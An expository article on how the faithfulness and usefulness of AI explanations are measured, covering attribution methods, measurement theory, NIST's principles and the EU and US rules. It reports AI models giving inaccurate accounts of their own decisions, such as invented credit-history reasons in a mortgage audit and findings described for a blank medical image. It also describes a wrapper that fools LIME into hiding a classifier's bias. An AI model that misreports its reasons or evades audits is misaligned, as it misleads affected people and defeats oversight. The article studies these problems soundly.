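# Measuring the faithfulness and usefulness of AI explanations

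## Kinds of explanation and the vocabulary of measurement

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the evidence or reasons that the system, or a tool applied to it, gives for an output or for the process that produced it. A bank's software may give reasons for refusing a loan, a program that reads X-rays may colour the region that most affected its diagnosis, and a chatbot may describe in words how it reached an answer. Researchers need to check whether such explanations describe what the system did and whether they help the people who read them. They have proposed many metrics for this, where a metric is a fixed rule for computing a score from an explanation and a model. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of the automatic metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 relevant publications, sorted their metrics into 41 groups, and reported that the field still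 had no consensus on which to use.

### A refused mortgage

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open language models on real US mortgage applications. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose from nine standard reason codes such as debt-to-income ratio, collateral and credit history. The researchers submitted each application twice with the same income, debts and loan, and changed only two lines about the neighbourhood. One line gave the share of residents who belong to minorities. The other gave the neighbourhood's income relative to the surrounding metropolitan area, which the researchers matched closely between the two versions. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications from heavily Hispanic districts in New York and 34.0% of the copies that placed the same applicants in mostly White districts.

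The neighbourhood changed the decisions, but none of the nine codes refers to it. The closest is "other", which gives an applicant no information. Some of the stated reasons were also plainly wrong. A model tuned for finance cited credit history for about half of the applications from majority-Black districts of Georgia that it denied in both versions, although the prompt contained no credit information. An applicant would easily believe that reason, and might spend a year repairing a credit record that had not affected the decision.

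These models had seven to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the ones a lender would probably use, and the researchers caution that the missing financial data may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The gap may therefore be a different size at a working bank, but the mismatch between the stated reason and the available information does not depend on that size.

### How the main kinds of explanation work

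Feature attribution gives each part of the input, called a feature, a number for its importance to one output. Three families of methods dominate.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The formula is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the attributions.

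Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The method adds features one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Suppose a model puts a typical applicant's risk of default at 20% and a particular applicant's at 70%. Giving the typical applicant this person's debts alone raises the risk to 40%, and giving them this person's loan length alone raises it to 30%. Debt adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. Loan length adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full difference of 50 points.

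Gradient methods compute how quickly the output changes when a feature changes slightly. One of them, Integrated Gradients, averages this rate for each feature along a straight path from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's total change along the path.

Each method depends on a choice that is not visible in the final numbers. With LIME, someone must decide which copies count as close; with Shapley values, what it means for a feature to be absent; and with Integrated Gradients, which starting point to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5,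 where 1 would mean identical rankings.

A rationale is a set of input parts identified as important, without numerical scores, such as the three sentences of a medical record that determined a diagnosis. It often consists of the few highest-scoring features of an attribution.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) gives the example of a refused applicant who would have received the loan with a debt-to-income ratio below 33%. Software finds counterfactuals by searching for small changes that flip the decision, and anyone with access to the model can confirm one by rerunning the model with the change. A true counterfactual may still leave out most of what affected the decision. For some of the applicants in the mortgage audit, "you would have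 been approved in another neighbourhood" was true, but none of the codes available to the models covered it.

Self-explanations are accounts in words that a language model gives of its own answer, either before or after answering. The model generates them in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process forces them to match the computation that produced the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the steps in written-out reasoning can form a valid derivation of the answer without being the steps that the model carried out.

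Some systems use one kind of explanation to produce another. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a language model turned attributions from SHAP, a popular set of tools for estimating Shapley values, into a letter telling an applicant that the length of the loan was the strongest reason for refusal. The study rated the letter fully faithful because its values, signs and rankings matched the SHAP numbers. This rating covers only the step from the SHAP numbers to the letter. If those numbers misdescribed the credit model, a letter that matched them perfectly would repeat the error.

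### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) tie faithfulness to the model's behaviour on a particular input and note that other authors call the same property fidelity or completeness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what a person can predict, decide or do.

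The invented credit history in the mortgage audit was plausible but neither faithful nor useful. It misstated the basis for the model's decision and would have led the applicant to fix the wrong thing. If a lender instead disclosed a correct attribution over 400 inputs, with the largest weights on the hour of the application and the type of phone, the explanation would be faithful, but most applicants would find it absurd and few could act on it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. If a model relies on the total interest due but the refusal letter cites the length of the loan, an applicant who shortens the loan also lowers the interest and may well be approved, even though the letter gave the wrong reason for the refusal.

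Readers also differ in what they can use. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant, who needs a short list with no false leads, with a scientist studying protein interactions, who can weed out false leads and cares more about missing a real one.

All of this is separate from whether the model's output is correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer and a faithful account of how it got there. Such an account is useful to an engineer because it shows where the fault lies. A wrong answer with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous, because the explanation can make the error harder to notice.

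Such explanations can be convincing. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), researchers replaced the image in a question about a heart attack with a blank one. Several models still described specific findings on the heart trace to support whichever answer they had chosen.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Most explanations have no equivalent of the biopsy that a radiologist can use to check a diagnosis. If developers already knew the model's reasons in a form people could read, they would not need the explanation.

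Anyone with full access to a model can record every multiplication it performs, but researchers have no agreed way to turn a record of billions of multiplications into a list of reasons. They therefore rely on indirect signs. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these signs rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

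Agreement with an expert about what the model should have looked at measures an explanation's plausibility and does not show what the model used. A heatmap, for example, colours the regions of a scan that an attribution method scored highest. If the colour falls on the tumour, the model may have used the tumour, or it may have used a label in the corner while the attribution method got it wrong. If the colour falls on the label, either the model or the method could be at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that people cannot confidently tell these cases apart by looking. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found explanations largely detached from the images, and could not determine whether they reflected the models' decision process or were rationalizations produced separately.

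### Measuring a temperature

Measurement science has a vocabulary for this kind of trouble, and a clinical thermometer is enough to introduce it.

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, here the patient's body temperature. The standard definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement. JCGM's *2.3 measurand* illustrates why a measurand must be fully defined. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C and the workshop is at 23 °C, even a perfect ruler gives the wrong length until somebody corrects for the steel's expansion, a few hundredths of a millimetre per metre.

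A procedure is valid if it measures what its users say it measures, and reliable if it gives consistent results when it should. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is consistent but wrong. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), systematic errors, which push every result the same way, threaten validity, while random errors, which scatter the results, threaten reliability.

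Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that could reasonably be given to the measurand after measuring. It belongs to the result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes from a reading. The digits 38.2 on the display are a state of the thermometer. "The patient's temperature is 38.2 °C, give or take 0.1" is a claim about the patient, and it rests on assumptions about the thermometer and how the nurse used it. Some uncertainty, which metrologists call definitional uncertainty, comes from the definition of the measurand. If nobody has said whether body temperature means the temperature of the mouth or the core, a better thermometer won't remove that uncertainty.

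Calibration connects readings to known values. Suppose a laboratory thermometer shows 1.0 in melting ice and 99.0 in boiling water at normal pressure. Its 98 divisions then span 100 degrees, so a reading of 25.5 means 25.0 °C. Traceability, as defined in JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations from the result back to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. A hospital's thermometer might be calibrated against the manufacturer's standard, and that standard against a national laboratory's.

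### When the quantity is abstract

No instrument can measure faithfulness directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use height and socioeconomic status to contrast properties that can and cannot be measured directly. Even measuring height requires some decisions, such as whether to include shoes and hair. Once those are made, each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors are unbiased, the average of many readings approaches the true height.

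Socioeconomic status is a construct, an abstract property that researchers must infer from things they can observe, such as income, education or occupation. Turning a construct into a measurement procedure is called operationalization. A researcher who uses income as a proxy for status can measure income almost exactly by averaging many payslips, but that precision doesn't show that income is a good proxy. Faithfulness metrics have the same weakness. For example, a metric may record how much the output changes after someone deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest. Computing that change more precisely doesn't show whether it measures faithfulness.

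Repeatable results are therefore weaker evidence of a valid measurement than they seem. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes a stricter test from the tradition of construct validity. Under this test, different acceptable procedures for measuring the same construct should agree, and systematic disagreement between them counts as evidence that the measurement has failed.

Researchers disagree somewhat over which science to imitate. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that physical measurement suits computer hardware, while the behaviour of AI systems may have more in common with psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. Faithfulness seems to fall between the two. It is as abstract as anxiety or intelligence, but researchers can rerun the fixed computation they are studying thousands of times on altered inputs, which psychologists cannot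 do with a person.

The history of the thermometer gives some reason for optimism about measuring explanations. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* recounts that Galileo and Fahrenheit built working instruments long before physicists had established the conservation of energy. But later makers had melting ice and boiling water as fixed points that anyone could reproduce. The closest equivalent for explanations is a reference model, which researchers build so that they know the correct explanation in advance.

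### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

The usual classification of evaluations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts them by how much they involve real people and real tasks.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. It needs no human participants, so a researcher can score thousands of explanations overnight. Human-grounded evaluation asks people to do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would alter that output. Laypeople can do these tasks, which keeps the cost down. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether real users doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, catch more errors or discover something new. Doshi-Velez and Kim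 say such a study should include human-written explanations as a baseline.

The classes do not exactly match faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. Human-grounded tests, for example, include choosing the better of two explanations, which mostly tests plausibility, and predicting the model's output, which tests a form of usefulness. The meaning of "functionally-grounded" has also changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for evaluations based on any formal proxy for interpretability, including how few features a model uses. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanations for language-processing systems, uses it for checks on how well an explanation reflects the model, which is faithfulness.

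Researchers tend to favour automatic evaluation because it takes fewer resources. The 2021 survey found that work on language systems rarely used application-grounded evaluation, because it takes so long and each study fits only one application. Doshi-Velez and Kim had argued that automatic scoring with a formula is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation being scored.

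## What NIST's principles and later rules require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out four principles that AI systems should follow if they are intended or legally required to be explainable: explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. The report describes these principles as a roadmap for NIST's later work on measurement. The European Union and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have since added their own texts.

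A laboratory that wants to certify explanations needs to know what to test and what result counts as a pass. If one of these texts supplies both, two laboratories that apply it to the same credit-scoring system should reach the same verdict.

### The four principles

The Explanation principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both. An output is a result or action, such as a refused loan. The process covers the system's design and workflow, including its documentation. The principle sets no standard of quality, so a wrong, uninformative or unreadable reason can satisfy it. The model in the mortgage audit would pass even though it cited a credit history that was not in its prompt. Phillips and colleagues kept the definition broad on purpose, because explanations have to vary with the system and the situation. They treat quality under the separate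 principles of meaningfulness and accuracy, so a laboratory can record a missing explanation and a false one as different faults. An inspector can check compliance by looking for an explanation, but has to decide how much of the process it must cover and whether every decision needs its own.

The Meaningful principle requires explanations that their intended recipients understand. Whether they understand an explanation depends on their knowledge, their role and what they want it for, and changes as they gain experience with a system. The evidence would therefore have to come from the recipients. A lender could show its refusal letters to a sample of applicants and ask them why they were refused, but it would have to choose the sample, the questions and the share of correct answers that would be enough. Even an explanation that applicants understand may not be useful, because they may be unable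 to do anything about the reason it gives.

NIST calls faithfulness "explanation accuracy". An explanation must correctly reflect the reason for the output, the system's process, or both. Phillips and colleagues note that researchers have standard measures of decision accuracy, meaning whether the output itself is right, but are still developing measures for explanations. A laboratory would need evidence that ties the explanation to the model, such as how the output responds when the features named in the explanation change. The principle sets no limit on error. It also accepts an explanation of either the output or the process, though a claim about one can be true when a claim about the other is false. For example, "Your debts caused the refusal" is a claim about one output, while "the system adds up weighted scores and refuses anyone below 600" is a claim about the process.

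Under NIST's knowledge limits principle, a system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended and only when it has enough confidence in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. Given a photograph of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird. Given a blurred photograph of a bird, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. A tester could submit a few thousand photographs of apples and blurred birds and count how often the program declined to name a species. The tester would also have to count the clear photographs of birds that the program wrongly rejected, because a program that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. NIST sets no confidence threshold, so the designers would still decide how blurred a photograph must be for the program to reject it.

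### When accuracy and clarity conflict

A complete account of a system may be too long for its reader, and a short one leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscientist who gives a colleague the technical details of a finding, but students and relatives simpler versions. They also discuss the US National Weather Service's tornado warning, which includes instructions to take action but not the forecasters' reasons for issuing it. The warning has so little detail that it would count as inaccurate on some metrics, but a longer message might delay people who need to act quickly.

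NIST's principles allow flexible accuracy metrics and suggest that there may be no universal or absolute metric. A laboratory could score a debugging report on how completely it describes the system, and a refusal letter only on the few factors it names.

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) warns that people can adjust the settings of an evaluation until it gives the result they want. Letting each developer also choose the metric makes this easier.

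It seems NIST could have set a stricter standard by allowing explanations to vary in detail while holding short and long ones to the same standard of error, but its principles do not separate detail from error. Phillips and colleagues quote a researcher who compares faithful explanation to the courtroom promise to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Only "the whole truth" conflicts with brevity. A short letter could list the two most influential of forty factors, with a note that the others are omitted, and contain nothing false.

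NIST's principles offer a partial solution, because a system may count as more explainable if it can generate several types of explanation. A bank could send the applicant a short letter and keep a full attribution for its auditors. Someone would then have to check that the two agree.

### The measures NIST found

Phillips and colleagues found that some studies measured meaningfulness by testing simulatability, which is whether people can predict a model's output for a given input or an altered one. Other studies gave people a task, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and compared their accuracy with and without explanations. Some researchers used questionnaires, and others measured a model's size or complexity, assuming that simpler models are easier to follow.

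These measures can disagree. NIST describes a study in which people could predict a less transparent model better than a more transparent one, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them. Questionnaires can also mislead, because a reader can be fully satisfied with a false explanation.

The techniques for measuring explanation accuracy are more varied. Some researchers treat the model's outputs as the correct answers and check how well the explanation reproduces them. Others delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and record how far the model's score falls, or randomize part of the model and check whether the explanation changes. For counterfactuals, one group measured the distance between the altered input and the original, which shows whether the change is small but not whether it reveals what most affected the model's output. NIST sets no passing score for any of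 these techniques.

Phillips and colleagues also describe a way to defeat such checks. Researchers wrapped a classifier in code that left its decisions on real cases unchanged but altered its responses to the slightly modified inputs that LIME sends. LIME then explained the altered responses, which hid the classifier's bias on real cases. A laboratory would therefore need to test a system on cases that the developer could not recognise as a test.

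NIST knew of so little work on evaluating knowledge limits that it left the topic out of its review. This is a little surprising, because a tester can count how often a system declines to answer without knowing why it does. It is harder to decide in advance which inputs lie outside the system's domain. That decision is easy for a picture of an apple but much harder for a self-employed applicant whose income pattern rarely appeared in the training data.

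### Are people a fair standard?

Doctors, judges and forensic scientists must also give reasons for serious decisions. Phillips and colleagues used published psychology research to apply the four principles to humans, and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable.

People can explain their decisions, but putting a decision into words sometimes makes the decision worse. As experts gain skill, their thinking becomes more automatic and harder to describe. People also detect lies better through indirect tasks than by judging directly whether someone is lying. Explanations can also fail their audience: one extensive study of forensic evidence found that most types of explanation that scientists give to juries mislead or tend to confuse.

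The findings on accuracy are the most relevant to AI. In experiments on "choice blindness", including one with jam and tea, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with another, and participants then give reasons for a choice they never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to identify someone.

People do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They are poor at judging their ability relative to others, but they often notice their own errors without feedback. Their confidence in a particular decision also predicts its accuracy better than chance.

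This research gives good grounds for distrusting a fluent explanation, but it does not provide a threshold for accepting one. A secret swap creates conditions in which introspection is likely to fail, so it cannot show how often a loan officer's everyday reasons are wrong. NIST's comparison also includes no study that scores human and machine explanations on the same scale.

Phillips and colleagues leave open whether machines should explain their decisions as well as people do or better. The case for a human standard is that if a machine didn't make the decision, a person usually would. If loan officers gave the wrong reason for a third of refusals, applicants would benefit from a system that gave the wrong reason for only a tenth.

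One argument for holding a model's explanations to a higher standard of accuracy than a loan officer's is that testers can check them by rerunning the model on altered inputs. Another is that a bank may use one model for every application, so a systematic error in its explanations would affect every applicant, while several loan officers would probably make different errors.

People therefore seem a reasonable baseline for meaningfulness, because the same readers can try to understand letters from an officer and from a machine. But people are a poor baseline for accuracy, because they perform weakly on it and researchers have not measured their performance on comparable tasks.

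### From the draft to the final text

NIST published a draft in August 2020 and accepted comments until 15 October. In NIST's announcement, Phillips said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

Google (2020) objected in its comments that the draft seemed to assume that every AI system needs explaining, although a person who dislikes a film recommendation can just scroll past it. It also thought that requiring reasons for "all outputs" was too much, and that general descriptions might serve people better in some cases. One example is Model Cards, which document a model's design, limits and appropriate uses. Google used GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to show how accuracy and clarity conflict. No one could follow an account of how all those parameters interacted to produce one output.

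Google sells AI systems, so it had an interest in lighter requirements. But it accepted that riskier systems, including those that review loan applications, might have to follow the principles more literally.

The final wording is closer to Google's position than the draft was. The draft, quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems*, required systems to deliver reasons for all outputs. The final version drops "all", allows a system to contain evidence without delivering it, and allows an explanation of the process instead of the output. Phillips and colleagues also acknowledge that some AI systems may not need explanations. They credit a public workshop and the comments as a whole, so Google was probably one influence among several.

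These changes made the Explanation principle more practical and harder to fail. A laboratory could have tested a system against the draft by sampling a thousand decisions and counting those without a reason. Under the final wording, a general description of the system might be enough, even if rejected applicants couldn't tell from it why the bank had turned them down.

The knowledge-limits principle became stricter. The draft allowed a system to operate under the conditions it was designed for or when it had sufficient confidence. The final version replaces "or" with "and". A program that confidently identifies an apple as a robin could satisfy the draft's wording but not the final version's.

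The 2021 report contains no metric, threshold or pass-fail test for explanations. NIST may have issued one since, but none had become the field's standard by 2025, when Seth and Sankarapu called the lack of standardized, reliable metrics a critical gap.

### The ISO/IEC specification

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025. According to ISO/IEC (2025), it describes methods for meeting different groups' explainability objectives and gives guidance on where each method applies.

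The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft has a clause on evaluating the explainability component, the part of a system that produces explanations. The clause is about two pages long, compared with about 27 pages on the explanation methods themselves, so it has little room for detailed test procedures covering so many methods.

The ISO/IEC draft's definitions are more helpful to a laboratory. In the draft, a rationale identifies causes that affected a decision, so the term covers more than a set of highlighted input parts. A justification is information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. Either counts as an explanation if people can understand it.

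Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of their neighbourhood, but the applicant's debts would also have been enough for a refusal under the bank's rules. A letter that cites the debts justifies the refusal. It counts as an explanation under the ISO/IEC definition, but it is unfaithful because the debts are not why the model refused. Before scoring the letter, a laboratory would have to ask the developer whether it is supposed to justify the decision or give the model's actual reason.

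The draft also defines behavioural accuracy as how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. If an explanation gives the rule "refuse anyone with a debt ratio above 40%", a laboratory can apply the rule to 1,000 applications and compare the results with the model's decisions. If 930 match, the behavioural accuracy on that sample is 93%.

The definition does not specify which sample to use or what score is adequate. Many refusal letters also give a reason without a rule, so the laboratory would have to decide which outcomes each reason implies. A high score would not prove that the explanation is faithful, since a rule about loan length could match most decisions of a model that uses total interest.

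### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates two relevant duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to give information about it to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain a decision to the person affected. For example, the provider could be a software company that sells a scoring system, and the deployer could be a bank that uses it to assess applicants.

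*Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Conciseness and completeness may conflict, as clarity and accuracy do in NIST's principles. AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques as one source of the required information.

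A laboratory can check that the instructions exist and cover the required items. It could also give bank staff the instructions and fifty outputs, and ask them what each output means. But Article 13 does not specify which questions the staff should be able to answer or how many of them must answer correctly.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the second duty. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Article 86 does not mention accuracy. A court would probably not accept a false explanation as meaningful, but the article sets no error limit that a laboratory could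 test against.

EU data protection law helps clarify what "meaningful" requires. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, recounts a case about a phone contract. An algorithm had rated a customer as financially unreliable, and the company refused to explain the rating, partly citing trade secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles that produced the actual result.

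BEUC argues that Article 86 should work in the same way, and that an explanation should let people recognise a possible breach of their rights and decide whether to complain. A laboratory could test this by writing refusal letters for cases with known faults, such as an income figure copied from someone else's file, and counting how many readers notice. This would test usefulness, but under a consumer group's interpretation of the law. BEUC wants official guidelines for deployers and warns that without them the right to an explanation could become a formality.

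In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Their reasoning, which covered all the requirements for high-risk systems and not only Article 13, supports the view that companies need more than the text of the Act to apply those requirements.

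Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the exceptions in the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, do not include it. It therefore appears to have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. It may have little effect yet, because the rules for classing systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. The European Union also exempted most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On a literal reading, a private bank that kept its current scoring system unchanged might not have to give refused applicants an explanation under Article 86, although data protection law could still entitle them to one. The Commission or a court could read these provisions differently.

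Seth and Sankarapu argue that without standardized metrics it will be difficult to ensure that systems comply with the Act. Lawyers might reply that many laws use open terms such as "reasonable", which regulators and courts apply case by case, and that "meaningful" can bind a bank in the same way without a numerical threshold. But a laboratory has to define "meaningful" before it can test whether an explanation is meaningful.

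For the applicant with a 70% predicted risk of default, debts added 30 points and loan length added 20. If the "main elements" of the refusal are the largest contributions, the bank should name the debts first. But suppose the bank approves anyone whose risk is below 45%. Shortening the loan to the typical length would cut the risk to 40%, and might be much easier than paying off the debts. If the main elements are the changes the applicant could most easily make to get the loan, the bank should name the loan length first. Article 86 does not specify which of these the bank must report, and neither NIST's principles nor the ISO/IEC definitions would settle it.

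## Deciding what an explanation claims

Suppose a letter refusing a loan names debts and loan length as the features that mattered. This could mean that the refusal depends on them, so the predicted risk would fall if they changed. It could mean that they are enough for a refusal, so the model would refuse anyone with the same debts and loan length, whatever else was in the application. If the letter gives numbers, they could also be predictions of how far the risk would fall if each feature changed.

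An explanation can be right on one reading and wrong on another. The applicant with a 70% risk of default had Shapley values of 30 points for debts and 20 for loan length, and those values are correct. But they are wrong if read as predictions of how much the risk would fall if the applicant had the typical person's debts or loan length. It would fall by 40 points with typical debts, or by 30 with a typical loan length. The tester therefore has to decide which claim to test before a score for the letter can be interpreted.

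### Three tests, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which a different explanation does best on each of three reasonable tests. The model has four features, A to D, and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Each explanation gives every feature a number, and the two features with the largest numbers form its rationale.

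| Numbers for A, B, C, D | Rationale | Mean squared error of the numbers (lower is better) | Score with only the rationale left (higher is better) | Score with the rationale removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The explanation that picks A and B exactly predicts the effect of changing any one feature, yet the model scores only 1 when given just A and B. The pair that gives the highest score on its own is B and C. Removing C and D together lowers the score most, although removing either one alone has little effect. All the scores are exact, so more data would not show which explanation is best.

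Naming the property being tested is also not enough to define it. Subhash and colleagues found that papers use the same term for different quantities and also have several terms for the same quantity. For example, one paper may call a property robustness while another calls it stability or even fidelity.

### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin and colleagues write such tests in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

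Faith_Σ(e; x, s) = A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with each ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input, s is the model's score for the output being explained, and Σ is the faithfulness specification, which consists of ν, ℓ and A. The tester makes a set of comparisons, assesses the model's response to each, and combines the assessments into one number. Higher numbers mean greater faithfulness.

- **Comparisons (ν).** This is the rule or probability distribution that supplies the altered inputs. Each comparison, ω, pairs the original input x with one altered version x′, such as the same application with different debts.
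- **Assessment (ℓ).** This rule determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. It might reward a large fall from s(x) to s(x′), a small fall, or a fall that matches the explanation's numbers.
- **Aggregation (A).** This rule combines the assessments. Most metrics take the mean, but some take a correlation between predicted and observed changes.

Testing the numbers in the explanation that picks B and C takes four comparisons, each with one feature removed. The score for each comparison is the negative of the squared gap between the predicted and actual change, so smaller gaps score higher. The four scores are −100, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −25.5.

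Shanklin and colleagues add conditions that keep the three choices separate. The tester must not use the model's responses to select the comparisons, and must judge each comparison only by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. When the assessments are single numbers, a better result on one comparison must not lower the total. The explanation must also affect the comparisons or the assessments, because otherwise every explanation would get the same score.

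They rewrote eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The metrics fall into three families, and the last three columns of the table contain one test from each:

- Correspondence metrics check whether an attribution's numbers predict or track changes in the model's score.
- Dependence metrics check whether the score moves when the tester disturbs the features that the explanation identifies.
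- Metrics of retained support and invariance check whether the identified features keep the score high, or whether it stays the same when the tester disturbs all the others.

Metrics within a family can still differ. Two of the dependence metrics count only decreases in the score, while another counts changes in either direction.

### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues consider three accounts of the disagreement. One is that researchers hold competing concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness, and so disagree about what kind of evidence counts. One researcher might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the reasons given, while another might be satisfied if removing the features it cites lowers the model's score.

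On another account, the metrics are noisy indicators of one quantity, like thermometers that give slightly different readings for the same patient. Researchers would then need to find and correct the errors.

Shanklin and colleagues defend a third account, in which faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of features or numbers doesn't make a definite claim that could be accurate, so the claim has to come from the setting. The account builds on work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who had called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed testing an explanation against the causal story that people read into it.

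The four-feature example is strong evidence against the noisy-indicator account, because the tests disagree without any measurement error. Some choices are harder to classify. Two laboratories that use different reference inputs might be testing different claims or approximating the same comparison in different ways, and Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this.

Shanklin and colleagues make a weaker case against competing concepts. The framework admits only metrics that evaluate explanations using the model's scores, so none of the eight suits a researcher who wants evidence about the internal computation. The metrics share a standard of accuracy partly because the conditions exclude metrics with a different one. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a shared general description does not rule out competing concepts.

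The conclusion also covers only attributions and rationales for a fixed model, which excludes tests that retrain the model. The argument may apply differently to other explanations. A counterfactual such as "you would have received the loan with a debt ratio below 33%" already makes a definite claim, so there is less to specify. A language model's statement that it refused "because of your debts" is as ambiguous as a highlighted feature. Many readers of such self-explanations want to know about the model's internal computation, so competing concepts may explain more of the disagreement about them.

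The test of construct validity described earlier treats systematic disagreement between acceptable procedures as a sign of failed measurement. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, then within the limits of their account, disagreement is such a sign only when the procedures have the same specification. Two tests of dependence that use the same features and reference input should agree, but a test of dependence and a test of sufficiency need not.

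This also makes it easy for developers to excuse a bad score by saying that the explanation was making a different claim. The excuse is credible only if they stated the claim before they saw the score and gave reasons for it. Shanklin and colleagues suggest three sources of reasons: the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules that govern it, and its purpose.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

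The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, govern the adverse action notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse. Under the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender must either state specific reasons or tell applicants that they have the right to request them. Under another passage, quoted in the forum thread *reg b adverse action*, it is not enough to say only that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

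The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must also give the actual reason even when applicants may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car, so the rules put faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

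US rules require lenders to give accurate reasons for denying credit, but not to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that it was too short. The rules don't set a number of reasons, though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) thinks more than four are unlikely to help. In 2022 the CFPB said that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues report that the underlying requirements remain in force.

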